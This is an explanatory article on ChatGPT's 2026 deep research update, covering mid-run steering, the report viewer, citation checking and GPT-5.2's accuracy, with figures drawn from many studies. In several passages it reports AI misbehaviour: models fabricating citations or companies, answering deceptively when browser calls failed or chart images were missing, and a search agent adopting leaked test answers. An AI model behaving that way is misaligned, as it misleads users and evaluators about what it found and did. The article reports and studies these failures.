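During a run, ChatGPT shows live progress and the current plan. *InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight frequent users of earlier deep research tools, some of whom found the progress displays too vague to act on. One user of OpenAI's tool could tell that it was searching or reading a page, but not what it was looking for. Another interviewee sometimes noticed a run drifting off course but could only "watch helplessly", and all eight wanted a way to steer runs.

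People who notice a problem don't always act on it. In the *Magentic-UI* user study, 12 people supervised three tasks at once, including working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. One participant noticed that the agent was taking prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust the result anyway. Another thought that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Many ChatGPT users will probably feel the same about watching a run that lasts up to 30 minutes.

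### Interrupting with a new instruction or source

A user can interrupt the run to narrow its focus or change the sources it may use. The pharmacist could begin with the three regulators and add a medical journal's website if the search found too little. Starting with the whole web and restricting the sources later is riskier, because pages the run has already collected might still influence the report. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to that material.

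Pan and colleagues show how a user can help partway through. In their demonstration, a headhunter wants to find the Chinese founders in the latest group of companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor. The agent collects names from scattered websites until the headhunter stops it and suggests first looking for a complete list of the companies. It soon finds one and starts working through it. Later the headhunter stops it again after noticing that some of the companies it is looking up aren't on the list, because the agent has invented them.

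Fifteen frequent users of deep research tools tried the system and rated its support for flexible steering at 4.40 out of 5. They could compare it with other tools only from memory, so the rating shows that they liked the control but not whether it improved their results.

Agents don't always follow instructions given mid-run. Ten of the 12 people in the *Magentic-UI* study changed the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success, and three were disappointed that it hadn't incorporated their changes. One complained that it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

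*SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can happen, called answer-target anchoring. The model finds the information for the new request but still answers the old one. In the paper's example, a model has worked out that Louis Dunbar played for the Harlem Globetrotters, a basketball team, when the user interrupts to ask how many countries the team has played in. A model with this fault might look up the countries and then answer "the Harlem Globetrotters".

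To measure the problem, Thakur and colleagues split multi-step questions and fed the steps to small open models one at a time, as interruptions. An older model with 3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), trained to search only on fixed questions, averaged about 34% on the original questions and 11.1% on the interrupted versions. A newer model with 4 billion parameters and the same kind of training dropped much less, from about 41% to 36.6%. When the researchers instead trained the models on runs with interruptions at random points, scores on the interrupted versions rose to 31.3% for the older model and 44.6% for the newer one.

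The interruptions were only part of the difficulty. When given all the steps at the start, the older model with ordinary training still scored only 16.5%, and the newer one scored 34.3%, slightly less than when it received the steps one by one. Both models evidently had trouble working out which of several linked questions to answer, whether they received the questions together or one at a time.

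These percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT, which runs on a far more capable model and writes long reports instead of short answers from Wikipedia-style text. In the tests, accuracy fell as the number of interruptions grew, and leaving a finished answer to an earlier question in the model's working text did more harm than leaving unfinished reasoning there. If the same is true of ChatGPT, it would be better to interrupt early and restate the whole question once than to make a series of small corrections.

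ChatGPT leaves the timing of interruptions to the user. Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research*, built a system called SteER that decides for itself when to stop and ask. Whenever the research could branch, it estimates how much each new line of research would be worth to the user and how much it would cost to pursue. It then works out the saving from dropping the weakest lines, which is their cost minus their worth. It pauses only if that saving is larger than the cost of interrupting, C:

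C = C₀ × (1 + pauses ÷ tolerance)

C₀ is how much the user dislikes interruptions in general. "Pauses" is how many times SteER has already stopped within the same broad topic, and "tolerance" is roughly how many questions the user will put up with there. Suppose C₀ is 0.2, the tolerance is 2, and dropping a weak line would save 0.3. SteER would ask the first time, when the penalty for interrupting is 0.2. After two pauses the penalty would be 0.4, so it would continue without asking.

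SteER scored 7.83% to 22.80% higher than rival systems, including OpenAI's, on how well its reports covered what a particular user wanted to know. Human readers preferred its reports on this measure in more than 85% of paired comparisons. The measure favours a system designed to learn the user's preferences as it goes, so SteER was likely to outscore tools that can't ask the user questions partway through.

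Occasional help from a user may also lead to more correct answers. On GAIA, the test of practical questions, *Magentic-UI* solved 30.3% of tasks on its own. With a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each task, it solved 51.9% and asked for help in only 10%. The improvement overstates the value of steering, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent failed to produce one.

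OpenAI mentions clarifying questions only before a deep research run, so someone who approves the plan and leaves until the notification arrives gets no benefit from mid-run steering.

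## The full-screen report viewer

Since February 2026, finished deep research reports have opened in a full-screen viewer. In *ChatGPT's deep research tool adds a built-in document viewer*, published in The Verge on the day of the release, Roth (2026) described a window separate from the chat, with a table of contents on the left and a list of sources on the right. Roth was describing a video from OpenAI, and other press accounts also relied on OpenAI's video or release notes, so the coverage is better evidence of what the viewer contains than of how well it works.

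Readers can use the table of contents to jump to a part of the report. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Deep Research Mode Gets a Fullscreen Document Viewer* describes the list of sources as a column that can "be expanded", so it may start out closed. OpenAI also lists an activity history, which shows how the research progressed, and downloads in formats including Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), Word and PDF.

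The 2025 display already had links in the text and a sidebar of steps and sources, but people had to use a copy button to move the report out of the chat, according to Popular Science's *How to use ChatGPT as a personal AI research assistant*. The clearest additions are the table of contents and the separate window.

### Checking one claim

In OpenAI's video, the user limits the research to American government websites such as bea.gov and census.gov, according to Android Central's *ChatGPT goes further with focused 'Deep Research' sources, more apps for users*. In an invented example, someone deciding where to open a furniture shop sets the same limit, and the report puts the 2023 median household income in one Ohio county at $71,000 and links to a table on census.gov.

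The shop owner clicks the heading on incomes in the table of contents, finds the sentence and opens its link. Finding the sentence is much quicker in the viewer than by scrolling through a chat, but opening the link takes one click, as it did in 2025.

Next, the shop owner has to find the figure on the Census Bureau's page. OpenAI doesn't describe any feature that highlights the supporting passage or takes the reader straight to it. Searching for "71," takes seconds if the table is short, but longer if the source is a 200-page PDF or ChatGPT rounded the number.

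The last step is to compare the number with the claim. The table has one column for households and another for families, and the $71,000 is in the families column. The figure for households, which include people living alone, is $58,000. The claim is therefore $13,000 too high, even though the website, county and year are correct and the number is on the page.

Mistakes like this seem to be common when AI agents write research papers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined nine such agents and found that most of their unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. Checking only whether the value appeared somewhere in the agent's files let almost all of them through. The agents were reporting their own experiments rather than web pages, but the shop owner would make the same mistake by stopping once the search found "71,000".

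A number can be correct even if it doesn't appear on the page. *Beyond fabrication* also tested a stricter checker designed to trace each number to the result it described, and most of the claims the checker couldn't certify were traceable. In a deep research report, a missing number might be the sum of two rows or a monthly figure multiplied by twelve.

*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports a survey of academic reviewers in which the most common request was for help finding the exact supporting passage (72 of 203). Thirty-eight wanted help judging whether the claim was faithful to its source. Only 28 asked for easier cross-referencing, such as a pop-up card or sidebar with details of the source, which is closer to what ChatGPT's viewer offers.

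Checking a whole report would take hours. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used a set of tools to check data-driven articles. They averaged 6 verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes each. At that pace, checking the roughly 52 cited claims in a typical 2025 deep research report would take three and a half hours. The true figure may be lower, because the participants also spent time choosing which claims to check.

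A spot check is more realistic. If about 11 of those 52 claims were unsupported, as in the DeepResearch Bench test, checking five at random would take roughly 20 minutes and have about a 70% chance of catching at least one. Catching one would show that the report had a problem but wouldn't identify the other ten or so, so the shop owner should also check any figure that the decision depends on.

### The activity history and exported files

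The activity history can also help users work out what ChatGPT looked at. Citations alone don't show this, because AI search tools visit pages they don't cite. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a paper on how brands appear in AI search, warns against treating citations as a complete record of what a tool retrieved. If the history includes failed visits, the shop owner might notice that ChatGPT tried to open a page of regional prices on bea.gov, got an error and moved on. That would explain why the report doesn't adjust incomes for the cost of living. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the history lists every page.

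The history can't show why ChatGPT wrote $71,000. An entry recording a visit to the income table would look the same whether the model read the households column or the families column. The steps ChatGPT showed in 2025 were a smaller model's summary, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it produces the current history.

Asking ChatGPT to justify the number afterwards doesn't solve this. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's explanation gives reasons why an answer is correct, which may not be why the model produced it.

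OpenAI lists the download formats but doesn't say whether links still work in an exported report or whether the file includes the activity history. Markdown, Word and PDF all support links, so exported reports could keep them. For anyone who needs a record of the sources, it's safer to check the exported file before deleting the chat, because deleting it also deletes its deep research outputs.

### How often people open sources

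No published study seems to have tested whether people check more claims in ChatGPT's viewer than they did in the old display. Studies of other AI tools suggest that many readers will rarely open a source, however visible it is.

The lowest figure comes from everyday searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. Google showed an AI summary for 12,593 of their 68,879 searches, and people clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025).

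Pew probably missed some clicks, since it recreated the summaries in April and recorded at most three links from each. But the click rate would still be very low even if it were several times higher. A better reason for caution in applying this result to deep research is that the median summary was 67 words long. Someone who has waited 20 minutes for a report probably cares more about where its claims come from than someone reading a short summary.

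Kim and colleagues gave people a stronger reason to check. They asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and showed them answers from a fictional chatbot. Four of the answers each person saw came with three links each. 189 people never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one for all four answers.

When people opened a link, they took about twice as long and got 60.1% of the questions right, compared with 49.2% when they had links but ignored them. Opening the links probably helped, but the comparison can't prove it, because people who choose to check may be more careful in other ways.

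In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. People who got answers with one or five citations checked them on only 9.8% of the answers. Even this figure is generous, because "checking" meant hovering the mouse over a citation to see its web address.

Professional researchers also skip this work. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers of academic papers said they don't thoroughly check references, and 13 of 75 authors who use AI said they cite papers it suggests without reading them.

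### Trust in wrong citations

Citations can make people trust an answer more, even when the citations don't support it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI summaries on nine topics, including gun control and vaccines. Adding references raised people's trust in the answers and willingness to share them. The increase was just as large when the references were invented or the links were broken.

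References clearly raised trust on three of the nine topics: inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI. They also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers, so they encouraged some checking as well as some misplaced trust.

Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted answers more when there were citations, but their participants trusted random citations less than relevant ones. People who hovered over random citations rated their trust in those answers at 7.55 out of 10 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

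This is mildly encouraging, since even a quick look seems to remove the unearned trust. But a random web address often looks wrong at a glance, while the census.gov address in the furniture shop example would look right.

Good sources can make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that agreement with wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2% when a bare "yes" or "no" came with links. When the answer also came with an explanation, as claims in a deep research report usually do, links reduced agreement only from 82.8% to 76.9%, even though they were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

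Contradictions in the explanation made a bigger difference. In the Brazil example, the chatbot answered "yes" but then gave figures that put only half of South America's population in Brazil (about 213 million of 430 million). People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the sample is small. Still, the result suggests a check that doesn't require opening any source. Readers can compare the numbers in a report's summary with those in the relevant section, and the table of contents makes this easy.

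### Source panels

Two experiments by Jiangen He and Jiqun Liu are the closest tests of a panel like ChatGPT's. In both, people wrote short essays on policy questions with the help of a chatbot that searched the web, and the researchers varied how the chatbot displayed its sources.

*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested 394 people. In the sidebar version, a card for each source appeared next to the sentence that cited it and showed the page's title, website and a short extract. People hovered over these cards 24 times on average, compared with 3.8 times when they had to expand a list to see them. But people rarely opened the pages in any version. The expandable list had the highest average, at 0.85 clicks per person.

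The sidebar also increased people's agreement with the policy they were reading about, compared with a version that showed no sources. This happened even with few citations, so a panel of sources can evidently persuade people who never read them.

In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with 372 people. This time participants watched a video on how to use the sources and had to cite at least four in their essays. They opened more sources, probably because of these requirements.

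| Display | Hovers over source cards | Times a source was opened | Seconds spent reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expandable list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Card shown on hovering | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| List below the answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Sidebar beside the text | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 |

On average, people using the sidebar hovered six times as often as people using the expandable list, but those using the list opened more sources and spent longer reading them. If ChatGPT's column of sources starts out closed, that may not be a drawback. Every group cited about 5.5 sources per essay on average, which is more than they opened, so many people must have cited pages after reading only the card.

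The sidebar did seem to help with long lists of sources. A language model scored the essays for critical thinking, and the difference in overall score between sidebar users and expandable-list users was roughly:

difference = −0.36 + 0.02 × number of citations shown

With ten citations, the sidebar group did worse (−0.16), and with 30 it did better (+0.24). The two displays perform equally at around 20. A typical deep research report had about 41 links in 2025, well above that number, so a sidebar would help if the pattern holds for long reports.

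The experiment is still weak evidence that ChatGPT's panel helps people catch errors. He and Liu didn't plant mistakes for people to find, and the essay scores measured skills such as combining sources and weighing evidence. Their sidebar also placed an extract from each source beside the relevant sentence, while descriptions of ChatGPT's viewer mention only a list.

### Highlighted passages

Taking readers to the exact passage appears to help much more. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) gave 21 people AI summaries of medical notes. Hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Some summaries contained errors that GPT-4 had made, such as a statement that contradicted the note. People answered 70% of the questions about those errors correctly with the highlights and 12.5% without them. They also took 1.8 minutes per question with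 the highlights, compared with 2.9 without.

People felt about equally confident with and without the highlights, so those who missed the errors mostly didn't know it. The improvement would probably be smaller for deep research. The experiment was small and used deliberately tricky questions, and a typical note was only about 300 words, whereas a deep research report can draw on dozens of long pages.

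The highlights can also be wrong. Medical experts checked 159 of the links GPT-4 had generated between summaries and notes, and found 129 completely correct. *HoT* (2025) describes a risk of misplaced trust. Highlighted facts cut the time 63 students took to check AI answers by nearly 25%, but the students were better at confirming correct answers than catching wrong ones.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of helping people check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person got the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, or an explanation written by a language model. About 30% of the facts were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the false version was that breeding success had risen by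 35%.

People judged the facts faster with the three paragraphs than with the full article, and about as accurately. The model's explanations were also quick to read, but people who relied on them missed more errors. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so this was a harsh test of explanations. They suggest that reading the whole source may be more accurate for more complicated facts.

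The shop owner could ask ChatGPT to quote the row and column headings for the $71,000, then find them in the Census Bureau's table. This takes more work than asking whether the figure is correct, but ChatGPT might answer that question with a convincing defence of a figure from the wrong column.

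## The move to GPT-5.2 and the accuracy of its cited reports

OpenAI promised more accurate reports but gave no test results to support the claim. It announced the move to GPT-5.2 on X, according to The Decoder, but neither the *ChatGPT release notes* nor the February note on the launch post mentions a change of model. Evidence for the promise has to come from tests of GPT-5.2 itself, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and from research on similar tools.

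### The models that GPT-5.2 replaced

Of the two older models, o3 did better than the smaller o4-mini on *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, which sells a rival research tool. Its 100 open-ended tasks cover ten subject areas and come from anonymised requests by Perplexity users. A Steel.dev leaderboard lists OpenAI's deep research at 52.1% with o3 and 41.9% with o4-mini, and Gemini's research tool at 59.0%.

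Perplexity had a commercial interest in how its rivals scored, and tasks drawn from its users may favor its product. These biases are less likely to affect the comparison between o3 and o4-mini, since OpenAI made both. If the ten-point gap is roughly right, users who had been using up their full runs and getting o4-mini for the rest of the month had the most to gain from the February update. OpenAI retired o4-mini from ChatGPT three days after the update, so it probably needed a new model for those runs anyway.

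Neither The Decoder nor Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* says whether deep research moved to the Thinking version of GPT-5.2, the Pro version, or one that OpenAI had trained further for research, as it had done with o3. The versions perform quite differently.

### GPT-5.2's own results

In its launch post for GPT-5.2, OpenAI included two tests that it had also run on the 2025 deep research.

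| Test | Deep research on o3 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 51.5% | 50.8% | 65.8% | 77.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with search and Python | 26.6% | 42.7% | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | not given | 25.7% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

BrowseComp tests how well a model finds facts that are hard to locate on the web but easy to check once found. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 14 points higher than the old deep research, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 26 points higher. This is the best evidence that the new model finds things the old one missed.

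GPT-5.2 Thinking did better on the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam without any tools than the 2025 deep research did with browsing and Python. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the model's stored knowledge or reasoning. This has a drawback for cited research, because the model can produce a correct sentence from stored knowledge and then cite a page that doesn't contain the claim.

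OpenAI ran these tests in a research environment, at the highest reasoning effort available. ChatGPT's settings can be lower. According to its release notes, OpenAI cut the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking in January, because users preferred faster responses, and again on 3 February. The notes don't specify which setting deep research used.

A long report also requires the model to remember which source contained what. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model must reproduce a particular answer from a long text containing eight near-identical requests and their answers. On the longest texts, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 77.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 29.6%. But on the longest texts in a long-text version of BrowseComp, which is closer to actual research, their scores were nearly the same, at 89.8% and 89.5%.

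OpenAI compared GPT-5.2 Thinking with GPT-5.1 on anonymised ChatGPT questions. With search turned on, the share of answers containing an error fell from 8.8% to 6.1%, which is the basis for OpenAI's statement that such answers were 30% less common. Without search, the share fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%, so nearly all the improvement depended on search.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for GPT-5.2, is more restrained, describing GPT-5.2 Thinking as about as factually accurate as its predecessor or slightly more so. It also reports a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. Another model with web access graded the responses.

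A rate below 1% sounds almost perfect, but it probably refers to individual claims, and reports contain a lot of them. If each claim has a chance p of being false, and errors are independent, the chance that a text with n claims contains at least one false claim is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 12 claims has about a 6% chance of containing an error, which is close to OpenAI's figure for ordinary answers. A report with 142 statements, the average for deep research in the August 2025 audit, has a 51% chance. The Decoder's article on the update also warned that the risk of mistakes grows with the length of the text.

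The system card also covers deception, which OpenAI defines as an answer misrepresenting what the model did or what it concluded while reasoning. Its examples include fabricated citations. OpenAI found deception in 1.6% of real ChatGPT traffic with GPT-5.2 Thinking, down from 7.7% with GPT-5.1. Both figures cover all kinds of deception and all kinds of questions.

Two of the harder tests gave less encouraging results for research reports. In one, OpenAI asked questions that needed browsing but made every call to the browser return an error. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered deceptively 9.1% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.1's 9.4%. In the other, OpenAI removed the images from questions about scientific charts and checked whether the model tried to answer anyway. GPT-5.2 did so 54% of the time, and 88.8% when the prompt demanded a strict format such as a single whole number. GPT-5.1 did so about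 34% of the time in both cases.

OpenAI's explanation is that the model prioritized following the format over indicating that it couldn't answer. A user who asks deep research for a table of twenty countries and four columns is also imposing a format. It would be sensible for the user to tell ChatGPT to leave a cell empty if it finds no figure.

### Citation support in the PwC test

None of OpenAI's tests measures whether the page behind a link supports the sentence that cites it. Onweller and colleagues at PwC tested this for GPT-5.2 and 13 other models, using 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. Each model ran in the same research agent, with instructions on how to format citations and a minimum amount of searching. A program then split the reports into sentences, paired each sentence with its link and fetched the page for the three checks.

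| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

At GPT-5.2's rates, a report with 40 citations would have about 39 links that open, 37 that lead to a relevant page and 23 or 24 that support the claim. The other 16 or 17 citations would not support the claim, though about 13 of them would lead to a working page on the right subject. A spot check of five citations would find at least one unsupported claim more than 90% of the time.

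GPT-5.2 ranked third of the 14 models on support, behind the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 but first among OpenAI's models. Newer models sometimes did worse than older ones. GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links, but its share of supported claims was 11 points lower than GPT-5.2's, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Opus 4.5. OpenAI's switch to a newer model is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the citations improved.

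Onweller and colleagues suggest that models that cite more get more of their citations wrong because they have more passages to keep track of. They note that OpenAI's models cited the most and had lower citation support than Anthropic's. But the two companies train their models differently in many ways, so the number of citations may explain little of the difference.

### More searching and less support

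A better test of that idea is to vary how much a single model searches. Onweller and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, capping tool calls (such as searches and page visits) at seven levels between 2 and 150.

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
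| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. The average is 42 points, which Onweller and colleagues write as "42%". Relative to each model's starting score, support fell by 79% and 28%, or 53% on average. At least 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages at every level, but more of those pages didn't support the claims they were cited for.

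More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. Even a short research run would make more than 10. The part of the 2025 log that OpenAI published on the *Scientific Reports* question alone contains 19 searches and page visits.

This can be true even though OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the model does better the more it browses and thinks about what it finds. OpenAI was measuring whether the model completed a task, and more searching gives it more chances to find the answer. But more searching also gives the model more pages to confuse when it writes up the results. For a question with one answer, a long run may be worthwhile even if some citations are wrong. For a report in which every figure matters, a few narrow runs might be safer than one broad one, though none of these studies tested that.

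The experiment doesn't show that extra searching introduces errors into claims the model would otherwise have got right. A report based on two pages is likely to stay close to what they contain, while one based on a hundred will probably make more comparisons and generalisations, which are harder for any one page to support.

### Problems with the PwC figures

In the PwC study, Onweller and colleagues used a language model to judge relevance and support. They calibrated it on support by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't give an agreement rate. Du and colleagues published an agreement rate for the DeepResearch Bench test they ran in 2025.

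Suppose the judge was so harsh that it wrongly failed one in five citations that did support their claims, and never wrongly passed one. GPT-5.2's true rate would then be 58.8 ÷ 0.8, or 73.5%, which would still leave 10 or 11 unsupported claims in a report with 40 citations.

For the relevance check, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't specify whether the same limit applied to the fact check. If it did, the judge would have failed any claim whose evidence came later on the page, which would have most affected claims citing long government reports and scientific papers.

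The way the program paired sentences with links may also have lowered the scores. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program attached it to all the earlier sentences that had no link. If a paragraph had three sentences of background and then a statistic with a link, the program would test the link against all four sentences, although the link may have been there only to support the statistic. Many readers would also take the link to cover all four sentences, so these failures still matter, but they are less serious than a false statistic.

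The number of questions is also unclear. In the results table, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a valid cited report for 83.3% of questions, and Pixtral Large, an open-source model, for 16.7%. Neither percentage matches a whole number of questions out of 130, but they match 25 and 5 out of 30, and all the other success rates also fit a total of 30. Each model may therefore have answered only 30 questions in the main test. GPT-5 Mini's 1,272 cited statements would then average about 42 per report, which is a realistic number.

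The search-depth experiment looks even smaller. The table gives no counts, but Claude's scores at 10 tool calls are exactly what 29 supported citations out of 39 would produce. The scores also don't match those in the main test, where GPT-5.4 got 47.7%, better than at any setting above two calls, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 54.2%, worse than at any setting. The questions or instructions must have differed between the two experiments. The direction of the curve is safer to rely on than any single point, especially GPT-5.4's sudden drop at 150 calls.

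ChatGPT's deep research has its own instructions and search system, and perhaps extra training, any of which could make its citations better or worse than those from PwC's agent. The study that found 58.8% and the one in which Du and colleagues measured 78% for the 2025 tool paired claims with links differently and used different judges, so the lower figure doesn't show that the update made the citations less accurate.

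The figure is also compatible with OpenAI's hallucination rate of less than 1%, because a claim can be true even when its citation doesn't support it.

### Where unsupported claims come from

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces citation errors back through three open-source research systems. In each system, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final report. ChatGPT's tool may be organised differently, but it has to do the same jobs.

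In an invented example, a town wants a report on buying electric buses. The notes list a range of 300 km, citing the manufacturer, and a 30% loss of range in cold weather, citing a transport agency. The orchestrator writes that the bus will cover 210 km in winter and cites only the manufacturer. The arithmetic is right, but a reader who opens the manufacturer's page won't find 210 km or any mention of cold weather.

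Hirsch and colleagues call this "insufficient citations". If the orchestrator had written 180 km without support in the notes, they would call it a hallucination. Their two other categories are claims with no citation and claims based on notes that had already lost their citations.

In AI-Q, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, where the agent's notes contained the information. Claims with citation mistakes are therefore more likely to be true than hallucinated ones, but a reader who has only the link can't easily check them.

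The error rate was 3.8% for AI-Q's extracts from single documents and 0.9% for another system's single-document summaries. AI-Q's rate rose to 62.0% when it summarised all the pages from a search together. This fits the PwC experiment, since a model that searches more has more pages to combine. It also suggests that the errors come less from reading than from losing track of which source each fact came from while writing.

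Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it raw extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised the share of fully supported claims by 5% without making the reports worse. Part of the problem is therefore fairly easy to fix, but most of it remained.

The analysis covered 20 research tasks and used an automated judge, which agreed exactly with human decisions on 76% of 50 sentences. For the third system, which ran on a small open model, 92.5% of the sentences sampled from its orchestrator contained mistakes, compared with 30.9% for AI-Q and 16.8% for the other system. The choice of model clearly matters, even if a newer one isn't always better.

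*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* looks at whole reports instead of sentences. For each of two open-source systems, it counts how many of 100 reports contain each of three faults. A report could have more than one fault.

| Reports with each fault, out of 100 | System using GPT-5 | System using Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted from the user's request | 51 | 7 |
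| Claims without support in the sources | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored conflicts or relied too heavily on one source | 10 | 23 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

The system using GPT-5 made up less material but often strayed from the user's request. The other system kept to the required structure and filled gaps with made-up material, much as GPT-5.2 did when OpenAI demanded a number from a missing chart. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it may have scored its own work in the first column leniently. If ChatGPT's deep research tool also tends to stray from requests, letting users edit the plan and interrupt a run addresses that weakness and might improve reports more than the new model does.

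The same study found that a right answer can come from a faulty search. On one set of 100 questions, GPT-5 Mini answered 41 correctly, but the judge found only 19 of its runs free of errors. In 75 runs, the model stopped before it had collected enough evidence. Benchmarks such as BrowseComp grade only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets full credit.

### Accurate citations of outdated pages

Citation checks can also pass a report that is wrong. If a report correctly cites an old news article that says a law is in force, it gets full marks for support even if a court has since struck the law down. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Citation-Alignment Fallacy".

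The researchers tested how well existing scores detect outdated information, using 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as TikTok's legal status in the United States. For each question, they produced one report with current information from December 2025 and others that simulated what a model would have known in January 2025 and January 2024. DeepResearch Bench's comprehensiveness score was almost the same for the current reports (50.02) and those that were eleven months out of date (50.04).

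Ben Avraham and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon's cloud business, were promoting their own evaluation method, but the example is a fair warning about all the citation figures above. A support score of 100% would only mean that the reports matched their sources. Someone who restricts searches to a few official websites has particular reason to be careful, because a page can stay online and look authoritative long after the facts have changed.

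### Test answers on the open web

Answers to tests other than GAIA have also leaked online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often research agents come across the answers to public tests while searching. It used six sets of medical questions and mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model from Alibaba.

They distinguished between search results that only pointed to a test's website, pages that contained the question, and pages that contained both the question and the answer. On MedMCQA, an older test based on medical entrance exams, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. In one example, it found the answer on a homework-help website, dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer.

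Once the agent had seen the answer, it got more than 95% of questions right on most of the tests. The leaks inflated overall scores by up to 4%, though this estimate is rough because it assumes that leaked and unleaked questions are equally difficult. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 90.2% on questions where its searches showed no sign of the test, and 86.1% on the others. The others were probably harder questions, on which the agent searched longer and so had more chances to come across the test.

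Commercial tools do this too. Gemini's deep research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. Tongyi DeepResearch did so for under 3% of the full MedQA set. Tools that search more thoroughly may get more of their score from finding published answers.

Wang and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked leaked answers for GAIA, but its launch post for GPT-5.2 doesn't describe a similar block for BrowseComp or Humanity's Last Exam. Inflation of 4% wouldn't account for the 15-point gain from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 on BrowseComp, particularly as both models could have found the same leaks. It could account for the gain of less than three points on Humanity's Last Exam with search.

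### Tests of ChatGPT's own tool

Researchers continued to test OpenAI's deep research after February 2026, but often used versions without the update. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) compares research agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 70 tasks like those management consultants do for clients. The OpenAI agent ran on o3, not GPT-5.2. Only 13% to 16% of each agent's responses were good enough to accept.

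OpenAI's o3 agent had the highest main score, 61.4, mostly because it failed badly less often. It received 35 zeros on individual criteria, compared with 62 for Claude and 74 for Gemini. Gemini's agent more often produced the best response to a task, so a consultant who planned to check and rewrite the report might prefer it. Someone short of time might prefer the more consistent o3 agent.

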